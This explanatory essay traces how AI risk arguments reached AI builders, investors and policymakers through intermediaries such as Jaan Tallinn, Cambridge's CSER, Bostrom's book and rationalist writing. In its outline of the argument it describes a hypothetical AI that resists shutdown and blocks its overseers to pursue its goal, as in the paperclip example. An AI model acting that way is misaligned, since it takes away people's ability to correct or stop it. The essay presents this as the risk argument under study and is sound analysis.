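# How AI risk arguments reached AI builders, investors and policymakers through intermediaries

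## Where the arguments came from and why they travelled second-hand

The AI risk argument is the claim that artificial intelligence more capable than people could pursue aims nobody intended, escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A few people outside the AI profession, chiefly the self-taught American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, did most of the work of developing it between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. In May 2023 many of the best-known scientists in AI signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many engineers, investors and officials who came to take the argument seriously had learned of it through an intermediary, such as a trusted colleague, an adviser, an investor or a blog about another subject.

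### The argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The argument begins with how AGI might turn into superintelligence.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) traces the later debate back to this idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adds hardware reasons to think progress need not stop at the human level in its 2025 statement *The Problem*. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving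 an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, a very capable system will not necessarily be kind, and its developers have to give it the right goals. MIRI holds that they do not know how to do this. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing down its goals, and it may end up with a different goal that happened to go along with high scores in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

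Loss of control follows from what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gathers resources. Even a system without a survival instinct would resist a shutdown if it had a goal and could predict that the shutdown would get in the way. In Bostrom's example, an AI tasked with making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it blocks its overseers because their interference would mean fewer paperclips.

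Critics have disputed every step of the argument that intermediaries passed on. Burden and colleagues point out that it treats a superintelligence as something that maximises a quantity, and that people, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously behave like that. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that the danger is real but thinks it comes from the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not any machine goes "rogue". Estimates of the risk are correspondingly far apart. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in, while the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

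### The people who worked it out

The ideas came from more than two people. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of early statements and found that the ideas had built up piecemeal, as ideas usually do. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, for example, was writing about human extinction through runaway AI in 1993.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the Extropians' mailing list. Tabarrok (2023), in *A double feature on the Extropians*, describes the Extropians as an online group of techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians. (Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death.) The group's founder, Max More, names both men as participants in a recollection published by Roots of Progress. Tabarrok repeatedly found parts of the present AI debate in the archive. In one exchange, Finney and Hanson (1998)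 discussed how fast progress might be after a "singularity", the point at which machines take over invention. Hal Finney worried that new ideas would leave the laboratories faster than society could absorb them.

The young Yudkowsky was among the keenest of these technology enthusiasts. In his essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he describes with embarrassment how he reasoned in 1997. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility gave him no reason to choose one way or the other. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it, and a superintelligence might succeed. He concluded that building one had to be right. In July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, says in its own history that its original goal was to speed up the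 arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

Then Yudkowsky changed his mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he traces the decisive moment to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a mindless device that forces the future towards a set outcome. He realised that the device, natural selection and human intelligence all narrow the future to a small region of what is possible, and that nothing about such a process determines which region. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity to no purpose, converting everything within reach into generic tools. MIRI dates this change to between 2000 and 2003, but the institute still aimed to build an AI for some time afterwards. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, it stated in its tax filings until 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

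Bostrom made the case for AI risk from within academia. He published *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* from Oxford's philosophy faculty in 2003, founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and brought the whole case together in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*.

Two communities did much of this work. The rationalists formed around the essays on clear thinking that Yudkowsky began posting in 2006 and LessWrong, the website that came out of them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good. Its ties with AI safety, the effort to make AI controllable and harmless, strengthened from about 2013. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, made AI safety a focus in 2016, and by July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Machine Intelligence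 Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

### Why the audiences would not engage

The people whose decisions mattered most were elsewhere. They were the founders, managers and researchers who make advanced AI (the "builders"), the investors who pay for it, and the officials who might regulate it. In 2008–09 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, convened a panel of prominent researchers on the long-term future, which left a good early record of what builders thought. One of its chairs, Eric Horvitz, said the profession would have had to respond sooner or later "given the rising voice of the technorati", according to Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) recorded overall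 scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel also suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were, so an official who consulted the profession that year would probably have been reassured.

Bart Selman, the other chair, later recalled on a conference slide in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel felt they were too alarmist. Being outsiders counted heavily against the people giving the warnings. Yudkowsky never attended college, and the science journalist John Horgan, who rather liked him, still wrote of "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but as a philosopher.

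Yudkowsky had done much of his writing on blogs, which also hurt the arguments' reception. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) drew on 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. Hobbhahn found that young researchers tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even ones that no journal had reviewed.

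The vocabulary was also unfamiliar to outsiders. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical treatment from 2001, Yudkowsky wrote of "benevolent goal architectures" and a "transhuman mind". He later used "coherent extrapolated volition" to mean what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers for a study published in 2025, and 77 per cent had never heard of that term or knew only the name. The figure for instrumental convergence, a central step of the argument, was 63 per cent. Field's abstract gives a different result, that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, which does not fit the survey's own table. The respondents least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts better, but the lack of concern may explain the unfamiliarity, since people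 who find an idea silly seldom study its terminology. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

The argument also suffered from its association with science fiction and futurism. Robot rebellions had been a stock plot since the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and the optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil was promising a singularity by 2045. Burden and colleagues recount that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Kurzweil and Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Outsiders sometimes lumped the futurists together, as Horgan did when he went into a 2008 interview assuming that Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. Zack Davis, a longtime rationalist, thinks such reactions explain why Yudkowsky had to "back up" and write about reasoning first. In a 2025 letter to the reporter Cade Metz, Davis argued that people in Silicon Valley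 found the essays on reasoning credible, whereas talk of immortality and nanotechnology sounded to them like religion.

Researchers also had their livelihoods to consider. Academics said openly that they needed publications and citations to get their next post, and that colleagues often regarded AI safety as "not serious". Grants also depend on publications and citations, so moving into the field put their funding at risk as well as their reputation. Of the people Hobbhahn spoke to, professors and postdoctoral researchers were the most dismissive, though he spoke to only a handful of professors. One of his explanations is that they had seen earlier waves of AI hype come to nothing.

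Still, most of the academics Hobbhahn spoke to were more open than he had expected, and 77 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A simpler explanation for the early indifference is that AI did not work very well. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that for most of his career his results had seemed far from human capabilities, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control. Selman saw opinion among researchers shift about five years after the panel, mainly, he said, because machine perception had begun to work. So builders who changed their minds may have done so because of an intermediary or because AI had improved. There is less evidence about investors and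 officials than about researchers, and it would be rash to assume that they held back for all the same reasons.

### Direct appeals and indirect routes

In a direct appeal, an argument's original authors try to convince the decision-maker themselves. An indirect route influences the decision-maker through an intermediary, another subject, or an incentive other than the argument. An intermediary is a person or body that carries an argument to an audience its author cannot reach. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an intermediary who vouched for Yudkowsky's ideas among engineers. The Singularity Summits, MIRI's annual conferences, offered a route through other subjects because they covered robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI. A well-paid job in safety research is an incentive regardless of what the applicant thinks about extinction.

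Indirect routes differ from lobbying, though the two can look alike. A lobbyist asks an official for a particular decision on behalf of a known party. For example, MIRI has drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and if its staff ask a minister to sign it, they are lobbying. If an adviser already on the minister's staff has read Bostrom and raises the danger in her own words as part of her ordinary work, the argument reaches the minister indirectly.

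Advertisers pay to put their own message in front of strangers. In 2025 a roadside advertisement in San Francisco promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. When an engineer gives her manager a copy, the manager opens it because of who gave it.

Teachers ordinarily say what their subject is. Hobbhahn, for example, stood at a scientific meeting beside a poster titled "AI safety introduction—questions welcome", so anyone who stopped knew what they would hear about. Many readers came to Yudkowsky's essays because they wanted to think more clearly, but MIRI's history lists the essays among his efforts to build a field.

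These distinctions don't show who is being honest, since an intermediary can be entirely open about where an idea came from and an advertisement can mislead. They are also less clear when money is involved, as when a funder with a view about AI pays the adviser's salary.

### Three questions to ask of every route

People may accept a conclusion because they have checked the steps, because they trust the speaker, or because it suits them. The reason matters, because people will listen to a bad argument as readily as a good one if they trust the speaker, but it is often hard to identify. Hobbhahn's conversations became much easier over about three years, and he could not say how much of this was due to his better pitch, his new standing as a doctoral student, the respected academics he could now cite, or the progress of AI itself.

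Fidelity is how much of an argument, including its qualifications, survives being passed on. Hobbhahn got a better reception when he left out extinction and began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of working out what happens inside a trained system. His listeners then heard something true and interesting, but it was a much smaller claim than Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making. Some researchers responded by redescribing the work they were already doing as safety work.

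People who accepted the arguments often did not act on them. Academics who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their research, and when Hobbhahn later spoke to lawmakers and journalists, he guessed that fewer than one in ten went on to spread the message or change what they did. Where people did act, the intermediary's effect has to be judged against what would have happened without the intermediary. People may also act in ways the messenger did not hope for. In 1997 Yudkowsky already believed that superintelligence was possible and would transform the world, and he took this as a reason to build it as fast as he could.

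## When a trusted person vouches for a stranger's argument

Vouching for an argument means publicly taking it seriously so that people who trust the speaker will consider it. The person vouching does not have to be its originator or an expert on the subject. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, is the best-documented example because he vouched deliberately and has often explained how he did it.

### How Tallinn came to vouch

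Tallinn found Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn was still at Skype and wondering what to do next. He told the podcast Manifold in 2026 that he wrote a program to make the essays easier to read. It sorted the posts by date, labelled the links and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying. Eventually he concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read, and sent him an unsolicited email.

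The two met in March 2009 at a restaurant at San Francisco airport and talked for four hours. Tallinn was a sceptic until then, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), but he had already written software to get through the other man's essays, so he was presumably partly persuaded before they met. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead traces Tallinn's concern to his investment in DeepMind, the London AI company, which cannot be right because DeepMind did not exist until 2010.

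Tallinn said in 2018 that he had checked the argument much as he would check a program. Programmers learn to specify a thought fully, because a computer will not fill in the gaps. So he looked for places where a metaphor conflated two different things, and asked whether a machine could in principle follow the reasoning. When he could not find a bug, he gave the conclusion some probability. He was most persuaded by I. J. Good's step in the argument, that an AI able to improve itself might do so repeatedly until nobody could turn it off.

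A check of this kind is better at catching confusion and missing steps than at catching a false premise. Careful reading cannot settle how much an AI gains from each round of improvement, because that is a question of fact. Tallinn seems to know this, since he says programming also taught him humility, because programmers feel sure their code will work, then run it and find that it does not. By 2018 he had spread his probability over more scenarios, including one in which AI systems surpass people without being able to understand or redesign themselves.

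He had also noticed that his career had given him a reputation, which he could use to vouch for arguments that he believed were true but that would otherwise be ignored. He would take these arguments to places where the people who had thought of them would not have been welcome.

Vouching did not always work. In May 2011 Tallinn discussed Yudkowsky's institute by telephone with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and they continued by email for more than a month. In the exchange, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky complained that he saw few technical credentials or accomplishments at the institute. Tallinn replied that he had been programming for most of his life and could "vouch" that its staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He also passed on an endorsement from Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer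 of AGI. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right".

Tallinn did not persuade Karnofsky, who wrote that he would change his mind if someone convinced him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". Tallinn, a Skype engineer, was not such a consensus by himself. Karnofsky imagined an AGI that worked like Google Maps, reporting the best plan and leaving people to carry it out. Tallinn answered that anyone could attach a simple program that acted on the reports, and that the result would be as dangerous as any other AGI. Karnofsky thought that a greedy owner was the more likely danger, and that the institute's research would do nothing about it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He doubted that the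 institute's notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever actually happened.

Tallinn had even less luck with the very rich. Early on he showed the investor Peter Thiel a list of things he might do with his time and his brand, with recruiting wealthy people near the top. Thiel told him that recruiting them would not work. In Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, recorded during the coronavirus pandemic, Tallinn recalls that he went on to speak to "about a thousand billionaires or so" and had very little to show for it. The number can hardly be exact. The two best-known converts among the very rich, Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had become interested in AI risk without him.

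### A taxi in Copenhagen and a centre in Cambridge

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn and asked him what he was working on. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) recalls that he already knew about the intelligence explosion and had heard that AI might be dangerous. But he had never met anyone who found the matter so pressing, and he had not expected it of a practical man who had made his career in software.

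Tallinn changed Price's idea of what sort of person believed the AI risk arguments, but added none that Price didn't already know. In Tallinn's telling, Price had heard the arguments many times and began to take them seriously because a practical software man did. This version is slightly stronger than what Price wrote, though the gist is the same.

Price then developed his own position, arguing that human intelligence, the reason we dominate other species, is an accident of biology, limited by such things as the width of the birth canal and a supply of about 1,000 calories a day. He thought technology would probably escape these limits, and that the level of intelligence, the one constant throughout human history, would then start to change. To people who doubted that machines could really be intelligent, he replied that what matters is whether they could control our environment better than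 we do. He saw no strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, but also no good grounds for confidence that we would come through reasonably well.

Price also knew Martin Rees, an astronomer who had been sceptical of people who predicted a singularity but had long warned about other technologies, especially biotechnology. He introduced Rees to Tallinn, and in November 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. *Humanity’s last invention and our uncertain future*, CSER's announcement, presented them as a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society and sat in the House of Lords. Tallinn has said he admires how cleverly Rees balances the craziness of the message against how people will perceive it.

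The centre turned a personal endorsement into an institutional one, so an official who would not have met Yudkowsky could accept an invitation from Cambridge. But it also somewhat diluted the focus on AI, which became one risk among several. One of the Cambridge scientists Price met, a zoologist, worried mainly about designer bacteria and found AI comparatively far-fetched.

It is harder to say how much the centre achieved. The main account is *Existential Risk*, a case study the University of Cambridge wrote for a national research assessment that rewards universities for showing influence. It lists more than 35 expert workshops and a new parliamentary group on future generations, whose coordinator testified that the group would not exist without the centre's research. It also credits the centre with changing what AI companies do. In 2018 the centre and Bostrom's institute at Oxford led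 a report on malicious uses of AI, which suggested that developers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it. OpenAI delayed publishing some results in early 2019. But OpenAI staff helped write the report, so the company may have been following its own view.

### Bostrom's readers and the scientists

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and reached people whom Tallinn had not. That August Musk tweeted that it was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that the book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. Bill Gates recommended it on stage the following month.

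The book's influence is easy to exaggerate. Kahn writes that Bostrom's views influenced Musk, but Musk had already raised the danger in a television interview in June 2014, before the book came out. Very little of a dense philosophical book fits into a tweet, so Musk's followers learned that a famous engineer was worried but not why a machine might resist being switched off. Altman took the danger seriously and within a year had co-founded OpenAI to build the technology.

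None of the three was an AI researcher, so people in the field could discount them. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about the risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell of Berkeley was harder to dismiss. He had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, and its first edition, in 1995, already contained a short discussion of what would happen if AI succeeded. From 2014 he warned about the risk in newspapers and lectures, and he was a leading signatory of the 2015 open letter on research priorities. Russell also described the problem in his colleagues' terms. AI researchers normally give a system an objective and make the system as good as possible at achieving it, and if the objective is slightly wrong, a more capable system does more damage.

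In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), Tallinn said that AI researchers had been "very dismissive" a decade earlier but that the mood had changed. Older researchers still resisted, he said, in a more subdued way, while capable young ones readily agreed that there was a problem. This is one man's impression, and young researchers who talk to Tallinn probably do so because the subject interests them.

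In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had done as much as anyone to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He said he had once thought AI was 30 to 50 years or more from being smarter than people, but no longer thought so. He already knew the argument, having discussed it with Bostrom in 2015, when he did not expect such machines before 2070. The performance of the latest systems changed his mind, as did the thought that digital minds have an advantage over brains, since thousands of copies can each learn something different and share it at once.

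### The two statements of 2023

Two public statements that spring collected many more endorsements. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Gates, Russell and the heads of the three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, who had been a sceptic in 2011.

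None of those three had signed the call for a pause, and Tallinn told Semafor that he was disappointed in the laboratories he had funded. Anthropic said that it does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. A month later its chief executive signed the one-sentence statement in his own name, though unlike the call for a pause, it did not call on him to do anything.

People also declined to sign the pause letter for reasons other than doubting the danger. Hinton thought a pause was unrealistic. Yudkowsky, whose argument the letter largely made, wrote in Time that it understated the problem and asked for too little. Tallinn told Manifold that the six-month limit was partly meant to make it obvious that no pause was feasible unless governments stepped in. Counting signatures would have misled a reader in both directions about how many experts believed in the danger, because the letter called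 for a policy.

LeCun signed neither statement. Nor did Ng.

### When an endorsement is evidence

Suppose a listener gives a strange claim one chance in a hundred of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. Then someone the listener trusts looks into the claim and endorses it. Suppose also that such a person would endorse the claim half the time if it were true and a tenth of the time if it were false. The endorsement is five times as likely if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the listener should multiply the odds by five. The new odds are 5 to 99, a probability of just under 5 per cent.

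If two more people look into the claim separately and endorse it, the listener multiplies the odds by five twice more and reaches 125 to 99, or about 56 per cent. But if the second and third endorsed it only because the first did, they would have done so whether or not the claim was true. Their endorsements therefore multiply the odds by one, and the probability stays at about 5 per cent.

A refusal to vouch for a claim is also evidence. Suppose a person would endorse a claim half the time if it is true and a tenth of the time if it is false. They would then decline half the time if it is true and nine tenths of the time if it is false, so a refusal multiplies the odds that the claim is true by five ninths.

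| What the listener hears | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One endorsement | 5 | 5 to 99 | about 5% |
| Three independent endorsements | 125 | 125 to 99 | about 56% |
| Three endorsements that all rest on one source | 5 | 5 to 99 | about 5% |
| Two independent endorsements and one refusal | about 14 | 14 to 99 | about 12% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether the real endorsers were independent. Tallinn got the argument from Yudkowsky, and Price paid attention because of Tallinn. Altman and Gates were recommending Bostrom's book, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been exchanging ideas since their days on the Extropians' mailing list. Musk and Moskovitz may well have come to the subject independently of Tallinn, but they may still have been influenced by the people he had been reading. Together,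 these endorsements are probably worth not much more than one or two independent ones.

Together, their endorsements count for somewhat more than one independent opinion, because most of them did some checking. Price gave his own reasons and reached a milder conclusion, so he wasn't just repeating what he had been told. Rees had come to his general worry about technology on his own, though that is stronger evidence about biological risks than about AI. Russell knew the same argument, since his textbook cited Yudkowsky by its third edition, but he was far better placed than a philosopher or an investor to find a technical mistake in it.

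Hinton and Bengio come closest to independent evidence, because both had known of the argument for years without acting on it and changed their minds when AI systems did things they had not expected. They were reacting to the same few systems, so their judgments are not independent of each other. LeCun had seen those systems too and drew the opposite conclusion. If one treats the three prize-winners as independent, they fit the last row of the table, in which 1 per cent rises to about 12 per cent. That is a large increase, but it falls well short of showing that the claim is true.

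People's motives affect how likely they are to endorse a false claim. Tallinn gave Manifold two reasons why the head of an AI company might acknowledge the risk. The leader may sincerely believe in it, or the staff may believe in it, and a leader who dismissed the danger would lose their respect and find it harder to recruit. Tallinn thinks many leaders are sincere, but a listener who cannot tell whether a leader is sincere should multiply the odds by less than five. Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the call for others to pause. An endorsement is more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make it, as Hinton did when he left his job at Google.

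### Arguing from authority, or winning a hearing

A critic could object that vouching is an argument from authority, and often from the wrong authority. When Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, Price's colleagues queued up to thank Tallinn because Skype kept them in touch with distant grandchildren. That is a good reason to like him, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

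The usual reply is that vouching only gets an argument heard, after which it must be judged on its merits. Price's own case supports this. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he has since argued more generally that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The essay was prompted by a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned the night before the launch that the cold might make the booster seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. For a threat to the whole species, he suggests that an acceptable risk would be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million.

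That bar is so low that endorsements are hardly needed to clear it. The listener in the example began at 1 per cent, which was already 100,000 times higher. But strangers predict many catastrophes, and nobody has time to look into them all. A trusted person can help by picking out the ones that deserve an afternoon's attention. Tallinn's background is a reasonable qualification for this, because the task requires someone who can spot a gap in an unfamiliar argument, and expertise in superintelligence did not exist.

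Price also relies on authority more openly than the usual reply allows. He says that people warning of the risk are "not fringe figures", and cites Russell's standing as a BBC Reith Lecturer. He concedes that major figures are on both sides, then asks readers to be sceptical of experts who are too dismissive. He defends this by arguing that wrongly ignoring the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. That is a persuasive argument for studying the risk, but a weaker one for halting a technology that might cure diseases, because a false alarm would then do serious harm too.

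The reply fails altogether when there is no argument to hear. The 2023 extinction statement, for example, contains only a judgement and a list of names. A minister who read it could decide whether to trust the signatories, but would have had to look elsewhere to find out why they were worried. Vouching for people raises the same problem. In Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019), an interviewer remarked that he had no idea how competent the safety staff at OpenAI and DeepMind were. Tallinn said that he could "definitely vouch for them", which the interviewer had little way to check. Tallinn added that it remained to be seen how well the companies would use these people, and that OpenAI was much better placed than DeepMind because it had grown up around safety. The next year Amodei left OpenAI. People interviewed by Semafor said that he and his colleagues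 founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

So it matters how many listeners examine the argument themselves and how many rely on the name attached to it. A survey experiment could test this by showing three randomly chosen groups the same argument, attributed to Hinton in one group, Musk in another and an unknown blogger in the third. No such experiment on AI risk seems to have been published. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of Hinton's warning from that of ChatGPT, which millions of people had been using for months before he spoke.

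## Reaching people through writing and courses on other subjects

Writing and courses on other subjects can change how people reason before they meet the AI risk argument, whereas an endorsement from Tallinn or Hinton can make a listener take the argument seriously without changing how they reason. People come for essays on clear thinking, a novel or advice about charity, and meet the argument months or years later, when some of its odder steps look familiar. The writer doesn't need much standing to reach people this way, so the approach suited Yudkowsky, who had very little.

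### Why Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning first

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky said that after failing for a few years to get other people involved in AI, he had decided to "start over" and teach them what they needed to know before they could follow the advanced arguments. He said his institute could not compete for support with a Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens unless people understood a few ideas from psychology and economics. These included scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a small disaster and a huge one, and the affect heuristic, the habit of judging things by the feelings they arouse. He also wanted people to compare options by expected utility, which means multiplying how good or bad each outcome is by its probability. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Someone who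 reasons this way may put AI ahead of the kittens even while believing that extinction will almost certainly not happen.

The resulting essays, which readers call the Sequences, also teach a way of using probability. When a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of sun, it should turn out sunny about seven times in ten. In his letter to the reporter Cade Metz, Davis explains that rationalists also assign probabilities to things that have never happened, including an AI catastrophe. Metz had said on a podcast that because nobody knows the future, people can claim whatever they like about it. A reader of the Sequences would instead ask how probable each claim is and keep track of whose predictions come true.

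These habits are useful for many purposes, but they also make the AI risk argument easier to accept. Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker who also worked on LessWrong, says so in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), an account of one round of grants by an effective altruist fund. He writes that the early arguments were "weird" and hard to test with experiments, so they could only catch on among people used to judging long chains of abstract reasoning. A critic could answer that wanting an experiment is a sensible safeguard, and that the essays trained people out of it. Scoring forecasts is only a partial substitute for experiments, because it works for forecasts of next year's AI systems, but a forecast of extinction cannot build up a record in the same way.

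Some of the psychology in the Sequences is also now in doubt. Soon after Yudkowsky finished them, researchers failed to reproduce the results of many well-known experiments, including some on "priming", the supposed power of small cues to change behaviour. The essays on probability do not depend on those experiments.

### A Harry Potter novel for mathematics prizewinners

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online, chapter by chapter. In this version, a scientist raised Harry, who investigates magic by forming and testing hypotheses. The book has had hundreds of thousands of readers, most of whom presumably wanted a good story.

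Some of them kept reading, including Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout. He described his path in the second year of his doctorate. He had come across the novel a year earlier, gone on to the Sequences, and then read about the problem of giving an AI the right goals. He thought the problem was serious, but decided it was "basically The Problem" only after finishing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He then worried that his route had taken too long to recommend to others. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 for research on AI safety.

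In the same round, the fund recommended $28,000 to give copies of the novel to the roughly 650 competitors at two mathematics olympiads, or about $43 per competitor. A private donor paid before the charity that had to approve the fund's grants had decided. Habryka's first main reason for the grant was that a substantial number of the community's "top people" had come in through the book, including some of that round's grantees and grantmakers. His second was that olympiad competitors were very able and young enough to change their plans. He admitted that the weakest part of the case was that he knew little about the team.

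Critics in the movement objected that nobody had shown that handing out the novel was a good use of $28,000, since it was free online and more direct material would be cheaper. Habryka replied that it would be wrong to press school pupils to join a community, and that he wanted them to think better and to think about the long term. The olympiad organisers also liked the novel and would not have handed out anything that read like a recruiting leaflet. However, the application had offered to add a leaflet on effective altruism and rationality.

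A separate effort in Russia has been larger and more explicit about AI. Mikhail Samin used crowdfunding to print 21,000 copies of HPMOR and began sending the spare ones to olympiad winners. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he wrote that he hoped to get hundreds to machine-learning students at a school run by the technology company Yandex, so that more people who understood the danger would be in a position to help prevent an arms race. According to *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?*, more than half of those who rated the book gave it ten out of ten. People who disliked such a long novel are less likely to have finished and rated it, and a high rating doesn't show that the reader went on to think about AI. Samin had contact details for about 1,500 recipients, but he said almost nobody had followed up with them.

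### Workshops in rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) has taught similar habits in person since 2012. Its workshops in and around San Francisco covered techniques such as the "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Anna Salamon, a co-founder, had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and the two organisations shared staff and office space.

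For its first few years, CFAR officially took no position on which causes mattered most. Then, in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) announced that CFAR cared about AI safety in particular and would concentrate on AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people seriously interested in how thinking works. She argued that the quality of the thinking limited AI safety more than the number of supporters did, and that spreading a conclusion without the reasoning behind it was useless.

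Her slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures forecast accuracy by squaring the gap between the probability given and what happened. A 70 per cent forecast of something that happens scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09, and a perfect forecast scores zero. One commenter pointed out that the aim should therefore be to lower the score.

The more serious complaints in the comments on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* concerned independence. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May was very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI, and said they had been willing to go partly because CFAR was, or at least seemed, separate from MIRI. Another agreed that AI safety was important but feared that participants would feel more pressure to accept this than to think it through. A donor planned to stop giving because they thought teachers who already knew the answer would be tempted to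 discover only the methods of reasoning that led to it.

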